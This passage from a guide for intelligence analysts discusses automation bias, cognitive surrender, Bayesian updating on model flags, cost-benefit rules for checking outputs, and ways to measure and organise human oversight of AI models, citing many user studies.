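An analyst's own judgement is useful even if the model is usually better. Suppose that on a yes-or-no question the model is right 96 per cent of the time, the analyst is right 80 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree in about 22 cases out of 100, and the model will be wrong in about three of those, or 14 per cent. When they agree, the model will be wrong about 1 per cent of the time. If she didn't form her own judgement first, she would have to assume a 4 per cent chance of error in every case. The difference is smaller if she and the model tend to make mistakes on the same cases.

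Designers can also build the delay into the software. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested several "cognitive forcing functions", which make people think at the moment of decision, as checklists and diagnostic time-outs do in medicine. Their 199 online participants looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with one of similar flavour. A simulated AI correctly identified the ingredient to remove three times out of four.

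Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and explanation at once. Others had to decide first and could then change their answer, wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, or click a button to see it. Another group had no AI. The results for choosing which ingredient to remove were:

| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
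| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs more than tripled correct answers on the questions the AI got wrong, although people with no AI still did far better on them. Overall accuracy barely changed. The figures imply that accuracy fell from about 72 to about 67 per cent on the questions the AI got right, which were three times as common as those it got wrong. People apparently rejected some good advice along with the bad. A forcing design therefore makes most sense where following a wrong output does much more harm than ignoring a right one.

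The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment does not show that deciding first works better than waiting 30 seconds. Deciding first has the advantage of leaving a record. Participants found the forcing designs more complex, and the more they liked or trusted a design, the worse they tended to do when the AI was wrong. On the full task, which included choosing the replacement, only people who enjoy effortful thinking improved significantly on the questions the AI got wrong.

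A review cited by Kahn and colleagues found that the most effective designs against automation bias encourage users to engage critically with outputs and verify them independently. But in the logic-puzzle experiment by Fregosi and colleagues, participants still gave up correct answers when wrong advice was labeled high-confidence, even though they had all answered alone first.

An analyst should be free to write "don't know" as her first judgement. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that people were less willing to give that answer after receiving AI advice, even when the advice was wrong and they had a financial reason to be accurate. The researchers chose questions that the AI would almost always get wrong, so the effect may be smaller or less harmful with a model that is usually right. Still, if an analyst has written "don't know" and later feels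 certain, she can see that her certainty came from the model.

### Cognitive surrender

Wharton researchers Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave describe "cognitive surrender", in which a model's answer replaces a person's own reasoning. They distinguish it from offloading, such as using a calculator, in which the person still directs the work. For *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026), they ran three experiments with 1,372 people in total. Participants solved seven problems, each with a wrong answer that comes quickly to mind. Most could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly instructed to answer some problems correctly and to give the tempting wrong answer to others.

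In the first experiment, people without the chatbot got 45.8 per cent of the problems right. People with it got 71.0 per cent right when its answer was correct and 31.5 per cent when its answer was wrong. They opened it on just over half of the problems. When it then gave a wrong answer, they followed it 79.8 per cent of the time. Their average confidence was 77 per cent, against 65 per cent for people without the chatbot, although about half of its answers were wrong.

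The fall from 45.8 to 31.5 per cent is a better measure of the harm than the 79.8 per cent, which is not the share of people who gave up a correct answer. The chatbot offered the mistake that people tend to make anyway, and those working alone got more than half of the problems wrong. The experiments also do not support the statement in *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots* that people rely on a model even when they know it is wrong. Shaw and Nave did not establish what participants knew, and the raised confidence suggests that many had not noticed the errors.

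In the second experiment, a 30-second limit made people less accurate but did not clearly make them worse at telling good advice from bad. In the third, some participants earned 20 cents for each correct answer and learned after each problem whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3 per cent of the wrong answers they consulted, compared with 20.0 per cent among the other participants, and they also followed slightly more of the correct ones. They had become more discriminating, which is better than a general loss of trust. But the experiment combined payment with feedback, so it can't show which one helped. Intelligence analysts also often wait years for feedback or never get it.

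Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a better system can be sensible. An analyst who speaks no Pashto surrenders no judgement of her own when she accepts a model's translation. The risk is greater when she could have formed her own view but didn't, and then presents the model's output as her own judgement.

Surrendering judgment to AI may also lead people to rely on it more. *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (2026) describes software engineering students who stopped evaluating AI output and turned to AI even more when they got stuck. One student let it program unfamiliar parts of a project, and it changed so much at once that the student could hardly tell whether it was on the right track. These are the students' own accounts, but an analyst who lets a model draft an assessment of an unfamiliar country could end up in the same position. She would do better to check the first few claims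 before asking for the next page.

### From a flag to a probability

An analyst with an estimate of her own can combine it with the model's flag. The arithmetic is easiest in odds, where a 10 per cent chance is odds of 1 to 9:

new odds = old odds × (detection rate / false-alarm rate)

The model from the strait flags 90 per cent of illicit ships and wrongly flags 5 per cent of honest ones. An illicit ship is therefore 18 times as likely to be flagged as an honest one, so a flag multiplies the odds that a ship is illicit by 18. If a port worker's tip leads the analyst to put the chance that a ship carries illicit cargo at 10 per cent, the odds before the flag are 1 to 9. The flag raises them to 18 to 9, or 2 to 1, which is a chance of about 67 per cent.

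The absence of a flag is also evidence. The model leaves 10 per cent of illicit ships and 95 per cent of honest ones unflagged, so not being flagged multiplies the odds that a ship is illicit by about 0.105.

| Suspicion beforehand | After a flag | After no flag |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 3.5% | 0.02% |
| 1% | 15% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 67% | 1.2% |
| 50% | 95% | 9.5% |

The top row shows the average ship in the strait, where the analyst has only the base rate to start from. Two analysts who see the same flag from the model can reasonably reach very different conclusions if one of them had a tip.

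The factor of 18 applies to ships in general, but this ship already looks odd. If the tip concerned a strange route and the model also reacts to strange routes, it will wrongly flag a larger share of honest ships like this one than of honest ships in general. Suppose it flags 30 per cent of honest ships with strange routes and still catches 90 per cent of the illicit ones. A flag then multiplies the odds by only 3, which raises the probability that this ship is illicit from 10 per cent to 25 per cent.

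An analyst cannot know how much a language model's written conclusion should change the odds until the office has tested the model on that kind of question. Suppose the model concluded "preparing to attack" in 60 per cent of the past cases that ended in an attack and in 40 per cent of those that did not. However persuasive its prose, the same conclusion in a new case multiplies the odds of an attack by only 1.5, which raises a 10 per cent probability to about 14 per cent.

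### Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose the flag comes from a model that reads reports, and is based only on the port worker's tip. The analyst has already counted the tip in her 10 per cent, so she has learned nothing new about the ship and her suspicion should stay at 10 per cent. If she multiplies the odds by 18 anyway, she counts the tip twice and ends at 67 per cent.

This is the reason to spend up to 15 minutes tracing sources, and to list sources as well as a number in the first record. She can mark each of the model's sources as already counted, new or unknown. Repetition can be hard to spot because the tip may reappear in translation or in a partner service's report. If there is also new material, she can rerun the model without the tip. If she can't find out which sources the flag is based on, she still knows that the answer lies between 10 per cent, if nothing is new, and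 67 per cent, if everything is, a range wide enough to justify checking.

A person's judgement adds most when it draws on something the model lacks. Field evidence for this comes from child-welfare offices. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline workers decide whether a report of possible abuse or neglect needs an investigation. Since August 2016, a model has given them a risk score from 1 to 20, based on county records. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examines a fault that fed the model wrong inputs, often zeros in place of real counts, so workers sometimes saw a wrong score.

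Workers were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. The pattern was weaker for scores that were too high. Workers could do this without detecting the fault, because they knew what the caller had said and could open the records themselves, which gave them evidence the fault had not affected. However, most of the wrong scores were close to the correct ones, and the errors were not randomly assigned, so the study can't show how often people catch a model's mistakes in general.

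*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a later randomised trial of a similar score in Colorado, with a sample of 4,681. Teams of about five social workers could consult the score for some reported families, chosen at random, and did so in at least 73 per cent of those decisions. Hospital admissions for injuries were 21 per cent lower among children in those families than in the control group, although the teams investigated no more families overall. The teams did not simply investigate the families with the highest scores. Their written notes suggest they talked more about matters the score did not capture, such as recent changes in a family's circumstances.

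The score was calculated from records that the workers could already open. Under the rule against double counting, a worker who had read and weighed the whole file should not have changed her mind because of the score. But the teams had only minutes for each family, so the score probably gave them information from pages that nobody had time to read. An output therefore repeats old evidence only if the analyst has already taken that evidence in.

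### When a check pays

Suppose a model's summary states that a shipping company changed owners in February. The office's tests put the chance of error in such a claim at 4 per cent. If the claim is wrong, a team will waste 500 hours investigating the supposed new owner. The analyst could search the ownership registers, which would catch 80 per cent of such errors. The value of that check is:

chance of error × cost of the mistake × share of errors caught = 0.04 × 500 × 0.8 = 16 hours

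If the search takes two hours, it saves 14 hours on average. It stops saving time on average only when the chance of error drops below 2 / (500 × 0.8), or 0.5 per cent.

Nobody knows these figures exactly, but even large mistakes in them often don't change the decision. With a 4 per cent chance of error, the two-hour search is worthwhile if the wrong claim would waste more than about 63 hours. The analyst doesn't have to decide whether the loss would be 300 hours or 700, because the search is worthwhile either way.

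The analyst should estimate the chance of error for the case in front of her, and comparing the output with her first judgement helps her do this. In the earlier example, the model was wrong 14 per cent of the time when she disagreed with it and 1 per cent of the time when she agreed. If a mistake would waste 100 hours, the same check would save about 11 hours on average after a disagreement and less than one after an agreement. Because the check takes two hours, she should do it only when she disagrees with the model.

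Starting with the quickest check usually makes sense. Opening the cited page might take five minutes and catch 30 per cent of errors, a benefit worth six hours. If the claim passes, its chance of error falls from 4 to about 2.8 per cent. Searching the registers is then still worth about 11 hours if it catches 80 per cent of the remaining errors.

A weak check can be worthwhile when an error is likely. For a claim about a general's motives, the best available check might catch only 10 per cent of errors. If the claim has a 30 per cent chance of being wrong and a mistake would waste 500 hours, that check would save 15 hours on average.

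The rule leaves out some harms. A check can lead the analyst to reject a sound claim, and a two-hour delay can make an assessment useless if the minister's meeting starts in an hour. When the analyst has time for only some of the worthwhile checks, she should begin with those that save the most time per hour of checking. Some harms, such as a strike on the wrong building, can't be converted into hours. The office has to decide in advance which of these harms always require a check, regardless of the calculation.

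### How soldiers and civilians revise

Two related experiments show how people revise a judgement they have already recorded. For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had a few seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile by the shape of its wings and tail. Most then received advice, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether the adviser was described as having "undergone extensive testing and training" or as still being tested.

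People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answer after AI advice about 20 per cent of the time. The rate peaked at 25 per cent among those with a moderate amount and fell to 16 per cent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little overestimate what they know. These rates do not measure automation bias directly, because some people who changed their answer were following correct advice. The sample also included few experts, with only 25 of 9,016 participants answering both of the survey's knowledge questions correctly.

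Some of the behaviour was sensible. People changed their answers more often when the aircraft was harder to identify and when the adviser had supposedly been extensively tested. Those who had correctly identified all five practice aircraft changed their answer after AI advice about 18 per cent of the time, compared with more than 25 per cent for those who had identified none correctly.

In May 2025 Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The main results come from the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to verify the advice:

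| Easier rounds with AI advice | Civilians | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong advice, as a share of all these rounds | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Followed wrong advice, as a share of rounds with wrong advice (adjusted) | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Rejected correct advice, as a share of all these rounds | 45.1% | 44.4% |

Cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as civilians, after adjustment for age, sex, practice scores, and background and trust in AI. The margins of error for the two groups do not overlap. Cadets also took more account of how thoroughly an adviser had been tested, which should affect how much weight its advice gets. They changed their answers nearly twice as often for an adviser with extensive testing as for one still in testing (8.5 against 4.6 per cent), while civilians hardly distinguished between the two.

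The results on rejecting correct advice are less reliable. Kahn and colleagues say they limited this analysis to rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. But it includes 516 rounds for the cadets, about as many as 236 people would produce if every easier round with AI advice counted. If so, the 44 per cent figure includes cadets who kept an answer the AI had just confirmed, and greatly overstates how often they rejected good advice.

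The experiment also can't show that military training caused the difference between cadets and civilians. Cadets correctly identified 77 per cent of the practice aircraft as friend or enemy, while civilians identified 52 per cent, barely better than guessing. Someone who is guessing has little reason to keep a first answer. The statistical adjustment helps, but five practice rounds are a rough measure of skill. The two surveys were also three years apart, during which chatbots became widespread, and only 45 per cent of the cadets invited took part. Participants had at most ten seconds for each aircraft, so the experiment tested quick recognition, and analysts with hours to read may behave quite differently.

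### After a visible error

A mistake that an analyst notices can affect how she treats many later outputs. Malamas and Koutras (2026), in *Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defences*, observed people sorting simulated security alerts with recommendations from an AI tool. People who met a misleading recommendation early kept verifying and overriding the tool long after it had begun to get alerts right. Those who saw a run of correct recommendations at the start came to accept recommendations almost automatically and described their decisions as "obvious". Assertive wording made people, including some who had been sceptical, more likely to accept a recommendation.

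The evidence for this pattern is thin. Malamas and Koutras report no sample size or effect sizes, and not all of their participants were security analysts. They also state that all participants saw the same alerts in the same order, so it is unclear how only some of them could have encountered an early error.

Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 Americans an AI tool attempting ten diagrams. The tool failed on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. To measure the effect of these errors, the researchers then had participants bid money for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents if it succeeded.

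| Failures seen in ten attempts | Average bid | Average winnings at that success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 cents | 45 cents |
| 3 | 24 cents | 35 cents |
| 5 | 21 cents | 25 cents |

Participants lowered their bids as they saw more failures, but by only 6 cents when the success rates implied a drop of 20 cents. They also undervalued every version of the tool, especially the best one. Some of this may have been ordinary caution or doubt about their own skill, since they had to write the tool's instructions themselves.

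The researchers had expected failures on easy diagrams to put people off more than failures on hard ones, but the difference in bids, 23 cents against 25, was not significant. An analyst should still notice which cases a model gets wrong. If it fails on short, simple messages but handles long ones correctly, she needs to check the simple messages she would otherwise have accepted without checking.

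People can evidently react too little or too much to an error, and their attitudes afterwards are a poor guide to their behaviour. Fike, Wang and Bashir (2026), in *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk*, reviewed six studies and found that few had measured what people did after a mistake. In one that had, reliance fell less than stated trust. Dietvorst and colleagues, by contrast, found that participants abandoned a statistical model after seeing it err, even though it performed better than they did.

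The model's record is a better guide to its reliability than the analyst's irritation at a new error. If the office knows of 4 errors in 100 outputs, a new one makes it 5 in 101, and the search of the registers that was worth 16 hours is now worth about 20. This small change is hardly a reason to abandon the model. But if the new error reveals a specific fault, such as reading feet as metres, the average error rate no longer applies to the affected outputs. The analyst should distrust every figure for a ship's draught until somebody finds out how common the fault is, but keep relying on the model's translations.

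### Noting why

The routine ends with a few lines like these, written by the analyst with the port worker's tip:

> Before seeing the model's output, I put the probability at 10 per cent, based on the tip. The model then flagged the ship, using tracking data I had not seen. I spent 40 minutes comparing its track with those of two other ships and found no fault in the data. I raised my estimate to 40 per cent rather than 67 because the tip and the flag both concern the route.

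The 40 per cent is a judgement, since she doesn't know exactly how much the tip and the flag overlap. But a colleague can see the reason for it and disagree. If inspectors later find only wheat on board, the note will also help her work out whether she gave too much weight to the flag or to the tip.

Analysts may be reluctant to record that a model corrected them. In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (Kim, Daneshi and colleagues, 2026), 157 people planned a course schedule with an adviser who, in some versions, overlooked an invalid course. Although everyone ended up with a correct schedule, the adviser's mistake lowered people's trust in the adviser, and when an AI caught it, their trust in the AI did not rise. The study tested a single, low-stakes exchange, but a minister who reads that software caught an analyst's mistake might react the same way.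 A record of the correction belongs in the working file, where colleagues can use it, and the finished assessment should set out the evidence for the analyst's judgement.

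## Measuring whether analysts rely on the model appropriately

A note on a single case shows how one judgement changed. An office also needs to know whether its analysts, over hundreds of cases, follow the model when it is right and set it aside when it is wrong. Asking them is the easiest way to find out, but their answers don't reliably reflect what they do.

### What trust scores and agreement rates leave out

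A trust questionnaire measures an attitude, which only loosely predicts behaviour. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's questionnaire scores accounted for about 18 per cent of the variation in how readily they followed an AI system's advice. People who used the underlying evidence more tended to score lower. A rise in an office's average score might therefore mean that fewer analysts are opening the sources.

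Some people rely heavily on a tool they distrust. For *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight graduate students who trusted their teaching assistants more than AI but used AI more, because it was always available and nobody would judge them for asking. One admitted, "I use it way more than I probably should." Eight interviews are too few to show how common this is, but a junior analyst reluctant to bother a senior colleague could easily do the same.

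An agreement rate is the share of final answers that match the model's. It does measure behaviour, but it also counts matching answers the analyst would have reached without the model, and it treats following good advice the same as following bad advice.

### Decide, see the advice, decide again

To measure reliance, researchers have people answer a question, see the model's advice and then answer again. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) derives two rates from this test. Both rates leave out cases where the first answer already matches the advice, because nobody can tell whether the person relied on the model or on their own judgment.

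switching rate = wrong first answers corrected after right advice / all wrong first answers that met right advice

holding rate = right first answers kept despite wrong advice / all right first answers that met wrong advice

Suppose an analyst and a model both judge whether 200 photographs show a missile launcher:

| First answers | Cases | Analyst right after seeing the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 120 | 120 |
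| Only the model right | 40 | 28 |
| Only the analyst right | 20 | 11 |
| Both wrong | 20 | 0 |
| All | 200 | 159 |

Her switching rate is 28 out of 40, or 70 per cent, and her holding rate is 11 out of 20, or 55 per cent. The pair gets 79.5 per cent right. The analyst alone would get 70 per cent and the model alone 80. Someone who picked the right answer every time the two differed would get 90.

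The model helped the analyst a great deal, but she did not help the model. She rescued 11 cases that it got wrong and spoiled 12 that it got right. Schemmer and colleagues give the general condition for a pair to beat the model alone, provided that nothing changes in the cases where the two agree at the start:

holding rate × cases only the analyst had right > (1 − switching rate) × cases only the model had right

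Here that would require 11 to be greater than 12. A difference of one case in 200 could be chance. The holding rate is based on only 20 cases, so her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 32 to 77 per cent. An office therefore needs a large test to compare two analysts.

Ten of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used an older approach that ignores the analyst's first answer. By that measure, this analyst accepted 29 of the model's 40 wrong answers. In 20 of those 29 cases she had already made the same mistake on her own, so the model misled her in only nine.

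Her agreement rate is 88.5 per cent, because her final answer matches the model's in 177 cases. Two other analysts with the same first answers could have the same agreement rate and very different results:

| | Switched when only the model was right | Switched when only the analyst was right | Agreement with the model | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst in the example | 28 of 40 | 9 of 20 | 88.5% | 79.5% |
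| Better judge of advice | 37 of 40 | 0 of 20 | 88.5% | 88.5% |
| Worse judge of advice | 17 of 40 | 20 of 20 | 88.5% | 68.5% |

Schemmer and colleagues tried the test on 200 people, who had to spot fake hotel reviews. Half also saw which words had influenced the AI. These explanations raised the switching rate from about 30 to 39 per cent, while the holding rate stayed near 70 per cent. Average trust was almost the same in both groups, at 4.45 and 4.40 on a seven-point scale, so a trust questionnaire alone would not have shown the change. Even with explanations, people's final answers were not significantly more accurate than their first ones. The task was hard, and people working alone did only slightly better than chance.

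An office needs both rates because a change can improve one and worsen the other. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples led people to switch to correct advice more often than feature-based explanations did. But people who saw examples also kept correct answers less often than those who saw no explanation. A combined score can hide this. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the overall score for appropriate reliance by two to four percentage points, but people overrode wrong advice no more often with explanations (37.7 per cent of the time) than without them (40.0 per cent).

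The test also changes the behaviour it measures. An analyst who has just worked through a question is better prepared to challenge the model's advice, and may also cling to her first answer. Schemmer and colleagues suspect that this partly explains the low switching rates in their study. If analysts normally see the output immediately, they will probably follow it more readily in daily work than in the test.

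### Relying the wrong amount, or on the wrong outputs

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) separates two mistakes that discussions of over-reliance usually conflate. A person can follow the model too often or too rarely overall, or she can follow it about as often as she should but in the wrong cases.

In the 200 cases, the analyst and the model disagreed 60 times and she ended with the model's answer in 37 of them, or 62 per cent. A perfect selector would have followed the model in 40, so the analyst relied on it slightly too little. If she had still followed it only 37 times but always when it was right, 177 answers would have been correct. The gap between her 159 and the perfect 180 therefore splits as follows:

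reliance loss = 180 − 177 = 3 cases

discrimination loss = 177 − 159 = 18 cases

This analyst needs help recognising which of the model's outputs are wrong. Urging her to trust the model more would do little good, because even if she followed it every time, she would get only one more case right.

Perfect selection sets the benchmark too high, since nobody knows the right answers in advance. Guo and colleagues instead define their benchmark as the best anyone could do with the information available. If some photographs contain no clue that the model has erred, part of the 18 is unattainable. Guo and colleagues also weight losses by how serious they are, so a missed launcher can count for more than a false alarm.

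They applied the framework to three earlier experiments. In one, the 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues on AI advice with explanations, people over-relied on the AI, but this lowered their performance very little. Most of their lost performance came from accepting advice on the wrong questions. In another, on fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained almost nothing from consulting them.

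In the third experiment, people predicted whether defendants would be re-arrested. Those who made their own prediction before seeing the AI's came closer to the right overall level of reliance, but were slightly worse at telling when to follow the AI. Recording a judgement first may therefore keep an analyst from relying on the model too much without making her any better at spotting its errors.

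The framework covers only a choice between the analyst's answer and the model's. It does not fit an analyst who starts with an estimate of 10 per cent, sees a flag that warrants 67 per cent, and settles on 40 per cent. It also does not show why an analyst is poor at telling when to rely on the model. She may be misjudging the model's accuracy or her own.

### Whether pairs beat the better partner

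Many experiments resemble the 200 cases. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 of them in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023, and most used AI that predates today's language models. The paper measured differences in performance with Hedges' *g*, the gap between two averages in standard deviations, where 0.2 counts as small and 0.5 as medium. Human-AI pairs did better than people working alone by 0.64, but worse than the better of the
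 person or the AI alone by 0.23.

The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. Where people did, human-AI pairs beat both by 0.46, and where the AI did, the pairs trailed it by 0.54. One group of researchers used the same design for several tasks, with an AI that was 73 per cent accurate on each. On fake hotel reviews, people scored 55 per cent alone and 69 per cent with the AI. On pictures of birds, they scored 81 per cent alone and 90 per cent with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when the AI is wrong.

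Generative AI has not changed the pattern so far. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and read newer experiments, and by late October 2026 had covered 420 papers on generative AI. Human-AI pairs beat people alone by 0.53 but trailed the better of the two working alone by 0.35. The 0.35 figure comes from only 54 experiments and shrinks to 0.20 without the outliers. Pairs did better where the person and the AI handled different parts of the task, although that comparison can't establish cause. The analysis includes only peer-reviewed work, which lags behind the newest models, and the researchers checked just 30 papers by hand at each stage.

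In a 2024 medical trial, a language model working alone scored much higher than physicians who used it. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, 50 physicians worked through written cases, some with the model and some without. Those with the model scored 76 per cent and those without it scored 74, not a significant difference. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it.

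People may do better when they can discuss a problem with a model. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2026) analysed how 667 people answered questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then in conversation with one of two older language models. People alone got 55.5 per cent right, GPT-4o alone got 71 per cent, and people working with GPT-4o did better than either. They improved even on questions that the model could not answer by itself. Riedl and Weidmann also examined an older experiment in which the AI gave one-way advice. People who received that advice did worse than people working alone on every question the AI got wrong, and they achieved only 21 to 38 per cent of the gain possible with perfect selection.

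*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) reaches a less hopeful conclusion about GPT-4o, that the AI alone is more accurate than the person and AI together. In its mathematical model, a more capable AI can make the pair less accurate, depending on how much the person's and the AI's evidence overlaps and how the person combines them. An office cannot tell from the literature whether pairing its analysts with a model will improve accuracy, so it has to score the model alone, the analyst alone and the pair on the same cases.

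Feedback may help analysts rely on the model appropriately. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-examines the papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis. Human–AI pairs tended to outperform both the human alone and the AI alone when participants received explanations and also learned whether they had been right, but tended not to when participants received explanations without feedback. The evidence is tentative, but most intelligence analysts work with explanations and no feedback.

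### What oversight is for when the model is better

If the model alone does better than the analyst and model together, the analyst's corrections make the answers worse on average. *Humanwashing* (2026) criticises the common claim that putting a person "in the loop" automatically secures both oversight and better results. *READY or Not* (2026) adds that mandatory oversight can give false assurance when reviewers cannot do the checking.

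It can still make sense to keep the analyst, because the model may not stay better. Suppose an adversary adopts a new kind of camouflage, and of the 200 cases, only the model is right in 20 and only the analyst in 40, the reverse of before. If she switches and holds at the same rates as before, the pair gets 78 per cent right, while the model alone drops to 70. The pair is therefore half a percentage point less accurate than the model alone in normal times, but eight points more accurate when the model fails in this way. Whether keeping her is worthwhile depends on how often such changes happen and how soon the office would otherwise notice them.

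The kind of error matters too. The 11 model errors the analyst corrected might be missed launchers, while the 12 errors she introduced might be false alarms that each took up an hour. In that case, pairing her with the model would be worthwhile despite the lower score.

An office can also use the analyst's judgement without showing her the model's advice. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) compares the usual arrangement, in which the person sees the AI's advice, with one in which the person and the AI assess each case independently. Independent judgements gave better results, even when the advice came with explanations, except where people were no more accurate than chance. In the 200 cases, the office could accept the 140 answers on which the analyst and the model agree and send the other 60 cases to a second analyst, who would have to get more than 40 right to beat the model alone. Even if she can't,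 the disagreements are a useful warning, since the model is wrong in a third of them.

Many systems send people only the cases where the model has low confidence, which is sensible in principle. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found that people who saw the model's suggestions on such cases adopted 77 per cent of the right ones and 61 per cent of the wrong ones, so they mostly repeated the model's answer instead of giving a second opinion. Here too it would be better to hide the suggestion until the analyst has answered.

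Approval becomes a formality when people have to approve too many outputs. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends approving individual decisions only where the stakes are high. Elsewhere, it recommends that people watch for exceptions or review overall results. Reviewing overall results is workable at large volumes, but people discover harm to individuals late. In an analyst's office, a person might approve each strike warning but check only a sample of the translations.

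### Monitoring live work

A formal test measures what analysts can do when they know they are being tested. An office has four main sources of evidence about everyday reliance, each of which can mislead: planted errors, sampled re-analysis, override logs and time records.

Planting errors is the most direct measure. The office alters some outputs, for instance by moving a date or removing a "possibly", and counts how many alterations the analysts catch, much as in the experiment with managers. The catch rate can also be used to estimate how many real errors they miss. Suppose analysts catch 15 of 20 planted errors and report 12 real ones in the same month. If they catch real errors at the same 75 per cent rate, there were about 16 and they missed about four. But planted errors are often easier to spot than real ones. If analysts catch only 40 per cent of real errors, there were about 30 and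 they missed about 18.

An analyst who rejects everything will catch every planted error, so the office should also check how many sound outputs she rejects. It should plant errors sparingly, because analysts who expect them will search harder than usual. It also needs a reliable way to remove planted errors before anything reaches a minister. Telling the analyst afterwards what she missed gives her some of the feedback that her work rarely provides.

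In sampled re-analysis, a second analyst redoes a random selection of cases without seeing the model's output or the first analyst's conclusion. This can reveal omissions that nobody thought to plant as a test. But the second analyst also makes mistakes. If the first analyst and the model together are right 79.5 per cent of the time, the second analyst is right 70 per cent of the time, and their errors are unrelated, the two conclusions will differ in about 38 of 100 yes-or-no cases, although only about 20 of the original conclusions are wrong. Someone has to examine the disagreements before the office counts them as errors. As with tests of the model, a small sample can easily miss a rare fault.

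An override log records each time an analyst rejects an output, and why. In the 200 cases it would have 23 entries, 11 of them justified. It would omit the nine cases in which she gave up a correct answer because of the model's output, which are the most important ones for an office worried about automation bias. A log of first and final answers would capture them. A falling override rate may mean that the model has improved or that analysts have stopped challenging its outputs. If every override requires a written justification and acceptance takes one click, the rate will probably fall even if the model doesn't improve.

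Time records are most useful for showing that a check did not happen. An analyst who approves a ten-page summary in 20 seconds has not compared it with its sources. A long interval is weaker evidence that a check did happen, since the analyst may have been doing something else. In the medical trial, physicians with the model took 519 seconds per case and those without it took 565, but that small difference doesn't show whether the physicians who had the model weighed its advice well. Recording which cited sources an analyst opened is more informative, until analysts learn that the office is counting and start opening sources they don't read.

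These records are more useful together. If approvals are getting faster, analysts may simply have become more skilled, provided they still catch the planted errors, but the office has good reason to step in if the catch rate is falling.

### The case against calibration as the goal

All these measures assess whether an analyst relied on an output as much as she should have. Benk and Sokol argue that this can be the wrong thing to measure. They give the example of a hiker at a fork in a foggy path with a storm approaching. An AI tool correctly recommends the shorter path. The hiker follows it, finds no shelter from the rain, slips and injures her head. Her trust in the tool was well placed, but she might have done better to wait, turn back or ask someone more experienced.

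Benk and Sokol treat relying on an adviser as only one way of handling uncertainty. A person can also follow a rule fixed in advance or move in small steps. Benk and Sokol distinguish three levels at which AI could help: choosing between options, choosing how to decide, and working out what the goals and options are. Calibration helps a person decide whether to delegate the choice between options, assuming the other two levels are settled. If a model correctly answered "has the fleet left port?" every day for a month, analysts who believed it would score perfectly on the measures in this section, even if the real preparations were under way at an airfield.

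Benk and Sokol make the same criticism of Guo and colleagues, whose calculations need known payoffs and a fixed set of answers. As with calibration in general, that objection matters less for translations, flags and photographs than for questions about motives. Benk and Sokol also concede that judging a decision by its process is difficult, because few people would call the hiker's choice a success, however carefully she made it.

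Even where calibration applies, it may achieve little in practice. In a simulation from *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, a decision rule with calibrated trust gained about 2.6 percentage points of accuracy with the stronger model and almost nothing with the weaker one. And if people use a tool because it is quick and private, as the students did, correcting their opinion of it may not change how much they use it.

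For open questions, an office could record whether the analyst considered an explanation the model had not offered, searched beyond the sources it cited, or changed the question after reading the answer. This record would not show that her judgement was right, and analysts could pad it with alternatives they don't take seriously. A senior colleague would have to read some of the assessments to see whether the alternatives had made any difference.

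## Organising review, training and accountability

When analysts miss half of the errors an office has planted, someone has to find out why and make changes. An organisation can easily appoint a person to oversee a model, but giving her the means to do it is harder because most of those means cost money or slow the work down.

### What an overseer needs

| She needs | A sign that she lacks it |
|---|---|
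| Authority to reject an output | Accepting takes one click, while rejecting takes a form and a manager's approval |
| Time to check | Her daily quota leaves three minutes for a check that takes 20 |
| Access to the sources | The draft cites a report that she is not cleared to read |
| Independent review | The second reviewer sees the first one's approval before reading the draft |
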